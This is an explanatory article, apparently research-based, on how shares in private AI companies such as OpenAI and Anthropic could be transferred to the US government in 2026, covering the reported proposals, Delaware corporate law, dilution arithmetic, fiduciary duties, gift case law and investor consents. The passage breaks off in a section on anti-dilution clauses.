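# How shares in private AI companies could be transferred to a government, and what corporate and securities law put in the way

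## What is being proposed, and what does it take to move a share from a company to a state?

A government can become part-owner of a company by buying shares, accepting them as a gift, taking them in exchange for something else, or compelling their transfer by law. In 2026 American politicians and technology executives were discussing whether the government should do this with the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most supporters wanted the public to have a claim on profits that would otherwise go to a fairly small group of investors. They disagreed about how large the stake should be and whether the companies should have any choice. There is no settled legal method for any version of the proposal.

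The relevant law is mainly US federal law and the company law of Delaware, where most of these companies are incorporated. "Private" here means not owned by a government, so it covers both publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, and unlisted ones.

### The proposals

The idea predates 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first proposed a government stake to the Trump administration in 2025, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Decoder. That October, in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Anthropic listed nine kinds of policy worth studying, including a national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf, with stakes in AI. Anthropic placed the idea among responses to fast-moving scenarios with dramatic job losses, and said the list did not necessarily represent its positions.

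OpenAI published its version, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The company called its ideas "early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments of their own. The passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* leaves government and the industry to decide together where the fund's first assets would come from, and does not offer OpenAI's own stock.

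Two months later, on 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund.

On 5 June, President Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that a public stake would be "a beautiful thing" and that his administration was talking about it. He gave no figure. Industry advocates had in mind stakes of 1 to 5%, Axios reported in *Trump* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes. It also calculated that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion, a valuation then in prospect, would be worth $60 billion.

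Anthropic returned to the question on 10 June with a framework that sorts policies by how much unemployment AI causes. For the mildest case, about 5% unemployment, it proposed a capital account for every American, an investment account that the government opens early so that it has time to grow. Anthropic (2026) suggested that policymakers fund these accounts in more ways, "including with equity in AI companies". It did not specify a percentage or offer its own shares in that proposal. For an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, the company listed sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing mechanisms, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake, according to another CNBC report cited by Universal Asset Owners in *The State Buys In*.

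In mid-June, administration officials were divided over where any shares would go. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The choice matters legally because a fund would make the state, or a body it controls, the shareholder, whereas shares placed in individual accounts could end up belonging to millions of households. Officials had made no decision, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly to the whole idea.

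The Financial Times reported the most specific proposal on 2 July, in an article The Irish Times carried as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Its executives suggested that other leading American AI firms also give 5% each, and that the shares go to a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Reuters, in a story published by CTV News, could not immediately verify the report. Other accounts, such as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, put the stake at 1 to 5%. OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The $42.6 billion is 5% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in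 March, and would come to a one-time sum of about $125 for each person in the US. Alaska's fund holds $91 billion for a single state and is paying each resident $1,200 in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

It is hard to judge how seriously to take the July report. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who described them as "very preliminary", and investors told the outlet that the offer read like a publicity stunt. At the end of July, Fortune found that the administration had made little progress on a national sovereign wealth fund, which Trump had first floated in February 2025. By early December 2026, no transfer of AI company shares to the government had come to light, nor had any signed agreement or executive order for one. However, the detailed reporting on the talks dates from June and July, and the lack of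 such reporting since then is weak evidence about what the parties have said to each other in private.

### Shares, charters and boards

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it, and it holds property in its own name. A share is a unit of rights against the company. An investor with a tenth of OpenAI's shares therefore has rights against OpenAI but does not own a tenth of its computers.

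Some of the rights are economic. A shareholder receives a dividend if the company pays one, and a portion of whatever remains after creditors are paid if the company closes. The shareholder can also sell the share, subject to any restrictions on it. The company's directors normally decide whether to pay dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expected none "in any normal sense for a very long time" from the AI companies. If he is right, a public fund that held their shares would have to sell some, or borrow against them, before it could pay citizens anything.

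The other rights concern control. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as most mergers. Under Delaware law, the board of directors, not the stockholders, runs the company. It appoints the chief executive and supervises the business. Altman can talk to a president about a 5% stake, but the board has to approve issuing the shares or delegate that decision within limits it sets.

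The board in turn must act within the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state. The charter sets the number of authorised shares, which is the maximum the company may issue. Outstanding shares are those the company has issued and does not itself hold. If a charter authorises 1,000 million shares and 900 million are outstanding, the board can issue up to 100 million more, provided it has not promised them to employees or lenders. To issue more than that, the company must amend its charter, which in Delaware generally requires a board resolution and a stockholder vote.

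A charter can also divide the shares into classes with different rights. Venture investors usually receive preferred stock, which typically entitles them to get their money back before holders of common stock, the ordinary kind, if someone buys the company or it fails. Founders sometimes hold a class with ten votes a share, and some classes have no vote at all. A percentage of a company can therefore mean different things. For example, if a company has 90 ordinary shares of one vote each and 10 founders' shares of ten votes each, all with equal economic rights, the founders own 10% of the company but cast 100 of its 190 votes, or 53%. If the company then gives the state enough one-vote shares to own 5% of the equity, the state casts only 2.7% of the votes, or none if its shares are non-voting.

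OpenAI already separates ownership from control. Its business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by its conduct. A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the corporation but legally controls it, The Next Web reported. Anyone proposing to transfer "5% of OpenAI" would still have to specify the class of share and whether the foundation's powers would change.

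### Two ways to move a share

A state can receive either newly issued shares or existing ones. To issue new shares, the board checks that the charter authorises enough shares of the right class and seeks an amendment if it does not. The board then approves the issue and decides what the company will receive in return, if anything. The company then enters the state in its register of stockholders. Existing holders keep all their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company, an effect called dilution.

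In an existing-share transfer, a current shareholder gives the state shares that are already outstanding. The total number of shares stays the same, and only the giver's percentage falls. The company may have little to do beyond updating its share register, unless its contracts with investors restrict transfers. A company cannot give away shares that belong to other people, so if OpenAI is the donor, it must issue new shares or use any it has bought back from investors. Repurchased shares are not outstanding while the company holds them, so giving them to the state dilutes every existing shareholder just as issuing new shares does.

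Whose stake shrinks depends on whether the state receives existing shares or new ones. If OpenAI's foundation gave the state 5% of the company from its own holding, the foundation would fall from 26% to 21% and no other investor would lose anything. If the company issued new shares instead, the foundation would fall to 24.7% and every other holder's stake would shrink in the same proportion. It is unclear from the July press accounts which option OpenAI had in mind. The Next Web wrote of "new shares", but no one had published any terms.

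### How many new shares a given stake requires

A company with 100 shares that wants to give the state 5% by issuing new shares has to issue slightly more than five, because the new shares also increase the total. If it issued exactly five, the state would own 5 of 105 shares, or 4.76%.

Let N be the number of outstanding shares before the transfer, n the number of new shares that go to the state, and f the fraction of the enlarged company that the state is to own. After the issue there are N + n shares, so

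f = n / (N + n)

Multiplying both sides by N + n gives fN + fn = n. Collecting the terms in n gives fN = n(1 − f), and therefore

n = f × N / (1 − f)

For a 5% stake, n is 0.05/0.95 of N, or one new share for every nineteen existing ones. For a 50% stake, n equals N, so the company must double its share count. A stake ten times as large therefore takes nineteen times as many new shares. In the company with 900 million shares outstanding and 1,000 million authorised, a 5% stake takes 47.4 million new shares, which the board could issue under the existing charter. A 50% stake takes 900 million, but the charter allows only 100 million more.

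The enlarged total, N + n, works out as N / (1 − f). A holder who began with a fraction h of the company still has hN shares, and so now owns h(1 − f) of it. Each holder's percentage shrinks in the same proportion:

| State's stake (f) | New shares needed | A 10% holder falls to | A 26% holder falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 N | 9.9% | 25.7% |
| 5% | 0.0526 N | 9.5% | 24.7% |
| 50% | N | 5% | 13% |

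In practice, N depends on which shares are counted. Young technology companies have promised shares to many people who do not hold them yet, such as employees with options and lenders whose notes convert into stock. Lawyers often use a "fully diluted" count, which includes these promised shares. A state that received 5% of only the outstanding shares would fall below 5% as the company issued the promised shares, and again whenever the company sold new stock to raise money, unless the state had negotiated some protection.

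Issuing new shares to a state dilutes existing holders' percentages, but the holders lose money only if the state pays less than full price. Suppose OpenAI is worth $852 billion and an investor holds 10%, or $85.2 billion. If the company gives the state new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, its value stays at $852 billion and the investor's stake falls to 9.5%, worth $80.9 billion. The investor loses $4.3 billion, and all the existing holders together lose the $42.6 billion that the state gains. If the state instead pays the full price of $44.8 billion for the same shares, the cash raises the company's value to $896.8 billion, and the investor's 9.5% is still worth $85.2 billion.

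These figures are approximate, because a headline valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, whatever its class. They also depend on the company's value staying the same after the gift, which supporters of the gift might dispute. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, suggested in the Reuters story on CTV News that a government stake before a stock market listing could ease investors' worries about regulation, though it might also prompt other countries to demand the same. Existing holders would break even on a 5% gift if the company's value rose by 5.26%, and on a 50% transfer if it doubled.

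### Five routes

The US government already owned stakes in roughly 20 companies by June 2026, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Lichtenberg reported. In July, Fortune (2026) put the total invested at $27 billion. The best-known stake is 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which the government acquired in August 2025 by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a semiconductor subsidy law, into shares. Axios judged that a deal with the AI companies would probably need its own act of Congress.

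Shares could move to the government in five ways. The company and its investors have a choice in three of them: a gift, an exchange for government benefits such as grants or licences, and a purchase. They have no choice in condemnation, where the government takes property and pays for it, or under an equity tax, which a company must pay in its own shares instead of cash.

In practice, it may be hard to tell a gift from an exchange. When news of the 5% proposal broke, OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Shares that a company gives the government while waiting for such a decision could look like they were given in exchange for a favourable one. If a court saw them that way, the company might argue that they were an illegal exaction, meaning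 money or property that the government has obtained without legal authority and can be made to return.

The directors' legal duties are the larger obstacle to an outright gift. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty. The law also forbids them to commit waste, which is a transfer of company assets so one-sided that no sensible business person would call the exchange fair. The compulsory routes avoid that difficulty, but the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, the government's appropriation of private property.

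| Route | Who must consent | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | The board for a new issue, or the holder for an existing-share transfer; investors with contractual vetoes; an official with power to accept | Directors' fiduciary duty and the rule against waste |
| Exchange for government benefits | The same company-side parties, and the agency that grants the benefit | Whether any statute lets the agency ask for shares; otherwise an illegal exaction |
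| Purchase | The board or the selling holders; Congress, which must supply the money | Lack of funds and of statutory authority to buy |
| Condemnation | Congress, which must authorise it; no holder's consent | Just compensation, which could cost as much as a purchase |
| Equity tax | Congress and the president, or Congress alone by overriding a veto; no holder's consent | A constitutional challenge to the tax, including a claim that it is really a taking |

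## May a board of directors give the company's shares away?

Under the plan reported in July, OpenAI would donate shares rather than sell them. A Delaware judge would first consider whether the company had the power to make such a gift and issued the shares properly, then whether the directors kept to their duties in using that power. A gift could pass the first test and fail the second. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), Delaware's Supreme Court stopped directors from bringing forward an annual meeting, even though they had complied fully with the statute, because their purpose was to keep themselves in office.

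This concerns shares the company itself hands over. If an existing holder gives away its own shares, the company's directors give up nothing. OpenAI's foundation could in principle donate part of its 26%, but the foundation's directors would have to justify the gift by its charitable mission, and state attorneys general supervise the foundation.

### The power to give

Section 122 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lists powers that every Delaware company has, even if its charter doesn't mention them. Paragraph 9 allows donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and sets no maximum. Giving shares to a fund that pays dividends to citizens seems to fit "public welfare", and federal tax law also treats a gift to the United States for exclusively public purposes as a charitable contribution. An earlier statute, the Delaware General Assembly's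 *An Act to Amend Chapter 65 of the Revised Code of Delaware*, already let companies help maintain "patriotic" bodies as well as charitable ones.

Paragraph 12 is an uncertain basis for a gift this large, although its wording looks even more apt than paragraph 9's. It lets a company transact any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority", but no court had interpreted those words by 2013. "Business" suggests something like making equipment for the army, and it is not obvious that extra money for a public fund aids the government's authority. It is also unclear whether the paragraph loosens the directors' duties or only adds to the company's powers. A supporter could argue that it must loosen them, since a company needs no special permission to do profitable work for the government. A careful board would rely mainly on paragraph 9 and record a finding under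 paragraph 12 as a fallback.

A gift of shares would not be void merely because it exceeded the company's powers. Under section 124, a stockholder can ask a court to stop the transfer, the company can sue the directors for its losses, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction or the company's dissolution. A stockholder who disputes the company's power to make the gift should therefore sue before the company transfers the shares.

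### Issuing the shares for almost nothing

When a company issues stock, it is legally expected to receive something in return, called consideration. Until 2004 Delaware's constitution allowed only money, work already done and certain kinds of property. Section 152 of the Delaware Code now also allows "any benefit to the corporation", which is broad enough to include goodwill.

Under Section 153, a company may not issue new shares for less than their par value, a nominal amount per share that the charter fixes and that usually has no connection with the market price. Young technology companies often choose $0.0001. Suppose a company worth $850 billion has 1 billion shares outstanding at that par value. To give the state 5%, it must issue 52.6 million new shares. If the company's total value does not change, those shares are worth $42.5 billion, or about $808 each, while their combined par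 value is about $5,300.

The state could therefore meet the minimum by paying $5,300. It could pay even less for shares without par value, which have no such minimum, or for treasury shares, which the company has bought back and may dispose of below par. The state should still make sure that the company receives the full consideration the board has set, because under section 162 a holder that has not paid in full for its shares owes the unpaid balance if the company fails and its assets do not cover its debts.

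The board can delegate the power to issue shares only if it sets a maximum number of shares, a time limit and a minimum price, and the delegate may not issue shares to itself. So the board could not let the Treasury issue itself stock, but it could grant the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares on terms set in advance.

It would be safer for the board to record truthfully that the company is receiving $5,300 and giving away the rest of the $42.5 billion than to declare that it has received $42.5 billion of goodwill. With a truthful record, the shares would be valid, and the dispute would be about the directors' duties. Declaring the goodwill is riskier because Section 152 makes the directors' valuation conclusive only if there is no "actual fraud". FindLaw's *Summary of 2004 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* cites Delaware rulings that read this exception more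 broadly than ordinary fraud. In one, from 1973, the Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, held that a valuation could be excessive enough to show bad faith or reckless indifference to other people's rights.

### What a court asks of the directors

Judges do not normally decide whether a business decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A stockholder who wants closer review has to rebut that presumption with evidence, for example by showing that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

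Courts also drop the presumption if most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were under the influence of someone who did, and they may drop it when a controlling stockholder is on both sides of a deal. The defendants must then prove "entire fairness", meaning a fair process and a fair price. A gift could hardly pass that test, since the company receives almost nothing for its shares.

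A gift to the United States should be fairly easy to defend on this point, because the government does not appoint OpenAI's directors and the gift would dilute any shares they hold along with everyone else's. A plaintiff would have to look for a more personal conflict of interest, such as that of a director whose other company is seeking a federal contract or an executive hoping for relief from an investigation.

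Even independent directors can still be sued for waste. Such claims rarely succeed, because almost any exchange can be defended as rational, but a transfer for nothing is the textbook exception. In *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979), Delaware's Supreme Court held that stockholders can ratify a gift or waste of company assets only unanimously. Read literally, that rule would let a single stockholder block any charitable donation, so the courts treat charitable gifts separately and ask whether they are reasonable.

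### Three gifts that stockholders challenged

The reasonableness test comes from disputes over much smaller sums. In July 1951 the A.P. Smith Manufacturing Company, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants with about 300 employees, resolved to give Princeton University $1,500. Stockholders objected. Under the older common-law rule, managers could spend company money on a good cause only if the company would benefit.

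Justice Jacobs (1953), writing for New Jersey's Supreme Court in *A.P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow*, upheld the gift. The company's president had testified that donations won goodwill and that universities supplied trained staff, and the objectors did not dispute the evidence. Jacobs accepted that reasoning and added that corporations had taken on social responsibilities as wealth passed to them from individuals, and could support universities "within reasonable limits". LexPlug's case brief, *A. P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow*, summarizes the rule as covering donations "voluntarily made" in the reasonable belief that they help both the public and the company. The word "voluntarily" could matter if a company gave shares under pressure from the government.

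Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld a company's charitable gift of stock in 1969. Girard Henderson controlled Alexander Dawson, Inc., and in 1967 had it give stock worth about $528,000 to a charitable foundation for a camp for underprivileged boys. He also controlled the foundation, according to LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*. The company's total income that year was $19.1 million, according to Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*. The plaintiff, a company that Henderson's former wife had formed, held 11,000 of the 40,500 common shares, according to Vice Chancellor Marvel's opinion. Marvel held that Delaware law allows any reasonable charitable or educational gift, and that the tax code's limit on deductions for corporate giving is a helpful guide to what is reasonable.

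The largest of the three gifts was for an art museum. Armand Hammer, the chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, and his foundation owned art worth $300 million to $400 million. After his talks with the Los Angeles County Museum of Art broke down, Hammer asked Occidental to build a museum that would bear his name. According to Justice Holland's opinion in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), Occidental would spend about $50 million on construction, including a garage for its own use, and an estimated $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years. It would also let the museum occupy the premises rent-free for thirty years.

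Occidental's directors prepared thoroughly. They received a 96-page legal memorandum ten days before the board met, and a committee of eight outside directors questioned lawyers and accountants before approving the plan. The committee at first had no lawyers of its own. After a Court of Chancery judge criticised this, the committee hired independent counsel and, according to the defendants, ratified its earlier decisions.

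Stockholders sued, and some of them agreed to a settlement that others thought far too weak. The Court of Chancery approved it with evident displeasure, calling the benefits "meager" but adequate given the plaintiffs' poor chances. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed, endorsing the reasonableness test and finding support in the record for the view that the waste claim would probably fail. But it was reviewing a settlement, so it did not decide whether the gift was lawful.

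### Could the test stretch to $42.5 billion?

The three gifts compare with a 5% stake as follows. The percentages are rough, because each case offers a different yardstick.

| Gift | Amount | Relative size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.P. Smith to Princeton | $1,500 | Far too small to be burdensome | Upheld |
| Alexander Dawson to a foundation | $528,000 | 2.8% of the year's total income | Upheld |
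| Occidental to the Hammer museum | $85.6 million, plus free rent | 15% of a year's pre-tax earnings; 0.4% of total assets | Settlement approved |
| A 5% stake in an $850 billion AI company | $42.5 billion | 5% of the whole company | No court has ruled on one |

A company may generally deduct charitable gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. If this 10% guide were a strict limit on gifts, a company would need $425 billion of taxable income in one year to justify a gift of $42.5 billion. An AI company that is losing money may have no taxable income, so its gift under the guide would be zero.

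Supporters can reasonably reply that the tax limit is only a guide, and that it suits gifts of cash. Giving away new shares dilutes a company's stockholders but leaves the company with the money to pay its staff and creditors. Most of a fast-growing company's value also comes from what investors expect it to earn later, so a judge could sensibly compare the gift with the company's total value instead of this year's income.

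Even on that measure, 5% is high. Occidental's gift was about 0.4% of its assets, so a 5% stake is proportionally about twelve times as large. When Princeton received its gift, New Jersey's statute let directors give up to 1% of the company's capital and surplus, and required a stockholder vote for anything above that. Delaware has no such rule, but New Jersey's limit gives some idea of what lawmakers once thought a board could do alone. The cases give some support to a gift of 0.5% or perhaps 1%. I would not expect them to support a gift of 5% unless the directors could also show a substantial business reason for it.

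### Goodwill and lighter regulation as a business reason

The main authority against a purely public-spirited gift is *eBay v. Newmark*, which the Court of Chancery decided in 2010. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, the classified-advertising site, and ran it largely as a free community service. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted several defensive measures, including an offer of new shares to any stockholder who gave the company a right of first refusal over their existing shares. Both men accepted the offer and eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.

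Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the new shares. He applied the entire fairness test because the two men had issued the shares to themselves. He also struck down a plan to dilute eBay's stake further if it bought more stock. The two had defended that plan as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service. Chandler held that directors who choose the for-profit form must try to promote the company's value for its stockholders. They may be generous, but may not adopt a policy that openly rejects that aim.

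According to The Next Web (2026), Altman argues for the 5% stake on the ground that a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way to let the public share in AI's gains. If the board of an ordinary corporation recorded only that reason, it would be in much the same position as Newmark. It would also need to record what the company expected to gain.

OpenAI could cite several ways it might benefit from giving the government a stake. The Irish Times reported that the talks came amid rising political pressure on the company. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it weighed whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. *OpenAI offers equity to US Government*, published by Law4Startups, a newsletter for startup founders, described the offer as a calculated attempt to win political capital and head off regulation. The newsletter's claim is commentary,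 not evidence of what the directors thought, but the motive it describes would be permissible under *eBay*.

Existing holders could gain from the gift under plausible assumptions. Suppose the directors believe there is a 12% chance that hostile federal action will cost the company half its value, and that a gift would remove the risk. The expected saving is about 6% of the company's value, slightly more than the 5.26% rise that existing holders need to break even. Under the business judgment rule, the directors would not have to prove the estimate correct. They would only need to have informed themselves and honestly believed the gift was good for the company.

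The estimate would still be easy to attack. A gift secures no enforceable promise, so the next administration could regulate the company as it pleased while the state kept the shares. If every leading AI company gave 5%, as OpenAI's executives suggested, none would gain much goodwill relative to its rivals. A record showing that the company expected a particular regulatory decision in return would strengthen the business case, but it would also make the transfer look more like payment for a favour. If that payment were illegal, directors who knowingly approved it would be acting in bad faith under Delaware law, even if the company profited.

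### What changes in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's directors have more freedom than craigslist's had, because OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is one too, but Alphabet is not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained that such a company doesn't have the usual duty to put enriching investors first, so its directors can pursue public goals even if that somewhat hurts the business.

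Section 365 of the Delaware Code imposes the directors' balancing duty but also protects them generously. Directors satisfy the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that every sensible person would reject. The board can therefore cite the public's gain as a reason in its own right, without having to justify the whole gift as marketing or protection against political risk.

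Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, who negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring, said in Delaware News (2025) that the company had committed to using its resources "to benefit the public". OpenAI's directors could cite that commitment to defend a gift of shares, but Jennings described it in general terms and did not address such gifts.

The wider discretion has limits. The board must still weigh stockholders' financial interests. The last of those conditions also resembles the test for waste, so a gift extreme enough to count as waste would probably fail here too. The gift may also fit the charter poorly. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity, and a fund that paid only Americans would serve about 4% of humanity. The directors could answer that they have to start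 somewhere, and under so lenient a test that is probably enough.

Section 367 also restricts who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, which at a valuation of $850 billion means $17 billion of stock. Once a company lists on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. A company would therefore face far fewer potential plaintiffs if it gave shares away before listing than if it did so afterward. A smaller holder might try to avoid the threshold by alleging waste or disloyalty instead, but it is not clear how a court would treat such a claim.

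Members of the public could not sue under these provisions. Section 365 states that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Citizens therefore also could not force a reluctant board to make the gift.

### Who could sue, and for what

Stockholders can bring two kinds of claim. In a direct claim, they sue over harm to themselves and keep what they win. In a derivative claim, they sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Since *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), Delaware courts have sorted claims by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy.

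An investor whose stake is diluted from 10% to 9.5% may be unable to sue directly, even if the harm feels personal. In *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021), minority holders of the energy company TerraForm Power argued that its controlling stockholder, the investment firm Brookfield, had paid too little for $650 million of new shares, which raised its stake from 51% to about 65%. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the company had suffered the harm, by receiving too little for its stock, and that the dilution followed from it. The claim was therefore derivative only. The court overruled a 2006 decision that had let minority holders sue directly when a controlling stockholder obtained shares too cheaply.

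A claim that the company gave shares to the state for $5,300 would almost certainly be derivative as well. The plaintiff must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially. The plaintiff must also remain a stockholder, so a merger that cashes out the investors usually ends the case, as it threatened to do in *Brookfield*. Any damages would go to the company, so the state, which would now hold 5% of it, would benefit from compensation for the shares it was given. An investor with a contractual right to block new shares is better placed because it can sue directly for breach of contract.

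The directors would probably pay nothing. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. The clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. It protects directors of a public benefit corporation more broadly, because a director without a conflict who fails to balance the required interests properly is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. Actual waste could still count as bad faith and leave directors liable, but no group of directors could repay $42.5 billion.

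An injunction is therefore the more serious threat, because clauses that limit damages do not stop a judge from blocking the share issue in advance. A stockholder who sues afterwards could ask the court to cancel the shares, but would then have to recover them from the federal government, which has its own defences.

In March 2025, Delaware amended its law in ways that mostly help boards. If some directors have a conflict of interest, approval by informed, disinterested directors or by a vote of disinterested stockholders can now protect the transaction from challenge on that ground. The amendments also define a controlling stockholder. OpenAI's foundation would probably qualify despite holding only 26%, because it can choose the directors, but a government with an ordinary 5% stake would not. The amendments also narrowed the company records that stockholders can inspect before suing, largely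 to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. They do not settle whether a board without any conflict may give away 5% of the company.

### The best case for each side

A gift would be easiest to defend if the company were a public benefit corporation and its independent directors followed Occidental's example and improved on it. They would hire their own lawyers and bankers before deciding, compare several sizes of gift, and record both the public benefit and the expected gain to the business. They would also put the gift to a vote of disinterested stockholders. A majority cannot ratify waste, but a challenger would struggle to argue that no sensible person could approve the gift after the holders of most of the shares, with their own money at stake, had approved it.

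An objector would first point to the price, which is $5,300 for $42.5 billion of stock. No reported Delaware case has upheld a charitable gift close to that size, and the leading case involved less than $100 million and ended in a settlement. The objector would add that the business benefits are speculative, that the state has promised nothing, and that the power to make reasonable donations does not include giving away a twentieth of the company. If the directors had acted because they feared the government, the objector could also argue that the gift was not voluntary.

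The objector probably has the better argument against a 5% gift by an ordinary corporation. The outcome is much less certain for a public benefit corporation, where careful preparation and a strong stockholder vote might well tip it in the board's favour. A 1% gift would be considerably safer for either kind of company. A 50% gift would be very hard for any company to defend without every stockholder's consent.

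## Whose consent is needed before the shares can move?

Even if a company's directors decide that they can lawfully give the government 5% of its stock, they may need other people's consent. Stockholders may have to vote on creating the shares. Investors may hold vetoes or a right to buy the same shares at the same price. If the company is listed, the stock exchange may require a separate stockholder vote. An unlisted company such as OpenAI usually needs more of these consents than a listed one, because venture investors bargain for rights that typically end when the company goes public.

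### Creating enough shares

The board can issue shares without a stockholder vote if the charter already authorises enough shares of the right class. If it issues more than the charter allows, Delaware courts treat the excess shares as void, even when everyone acted in good faith. Since 2014 a company has been able to repair such a mistake by ratifying the share issue or asking the Court of Chancery to validate it, but a government is unlikely to want to rely on that.

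A company with no authorised shares left must amend its charter under Section 242 of the Delaware Code before it can issue more. In an unlisted company, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve the amendment, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Since 2023, increasing the authorised shares of a class listed on a national exchange has generally required only more votes for than against.

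Section 242 also gives a class of stock a separate vote on some charter amendments, including those that change the number of authorised shares of that class and those that harm its special rights. Many charters remove the separate vote on the number of authorised shares, as the statute permits, so that all voting stockholders decide together.

Dilution alone does not count as such a harm. In *Hartford Accident & Indemnity v. W.S. Dickey Clay* (1942), Delaware's Supreme Court held that new stock ranking ahead of an existing class did not alter that class's special rights, although it made the older shares less attractive. The court took a similarly narrow view in the *Fox Corporation/Snap* litigation (2024), where holders of non-voting shares wanted a class vote on an amendment that protected officers from some lawsuits. The court ruled against them because the right to sue was not specific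 to their class.

A 50% transfer, which doubles the share count, is much more likely than a 5% gift to need a stockholder vote, unless a federal statute overrides the charter.

Boards of listed companies can often set the terms of new preferred stock themselves. *Description of Capital Stock*, the law firm Cooley's template for companies going public, provides for "undesignated" preferred stock. The charter authorises these shares without fixing their terms, and the board later sets the dividend, voting and conversion rights. A board with enough of this stock available could create a special series for the state without a stockholder vote.

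### Investors' vetoes and rights to buy

Venture investors rarely rely on the statute. The charter usually lists actions that the company may not take without the consent of a stated percentage of the preferred holders. These typically include changing the preferred stock's terms, creating shares that rank equal to or above it, and selling the company. A gift of preferred stock would probably need this consent, but a gift of already authorised common stock may not.

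The exact words matter because Delaware courts read these vetoes strictly. In *Benchmark Capital v. Vague* (2002), an investor could veto charter amendments that harmed its preferred stock. The company planned to make equivalent changes through a merger, which the veto did not mention, and the Court of Chancery refused to stop the merger.

A pre-emptive right lets an existing shareholder buy enough of a new share issue to keep its percentage of the company. Delaware stockholders have no such right unless the charter or a contract grants one, but large private investors often negotiate for it, usually with exceptions for employee shares and certain commercial deals. A gift of new shares to a government does not fit these exceptions very well.

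A pre-emptive right would be unusually valuable here because the investor would pay the same price as the state. If the $850 billion company issued 52.6 million shares for their combined par value of about $5,300, an investor with 10% of the company and a standard pre-emptive right could buy a tenth of those shares, worth about $4.25 billion, for roughly $530. The state would then receive less than the board intended unless the company obtained a waiver or issued more shares. Investors' agreements commonly let a specified majority waive the right for everyone.

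### Who pays when a gift triggers an anti-dilution clause

Price-based anti-dilution clauses protect preferred investors if the company later issues stock for less than they paid. Each preferred share converts into common stock at a conversion price, which normally starts at what the investor paid for the share. If an investor paid $100 a share and the clause lowers the conversion price to $50, each preferred share converts into two common shares instead of one.

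The most common version uses a weighted average:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) / (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the issue, counting preferred shares as if their holders had converted them. B is the number of shares that the money received would have bought at the old conversion price, and C is the number of new shares issued. If the shares are a gift, the company receives almost nothing, so B is close to zero.

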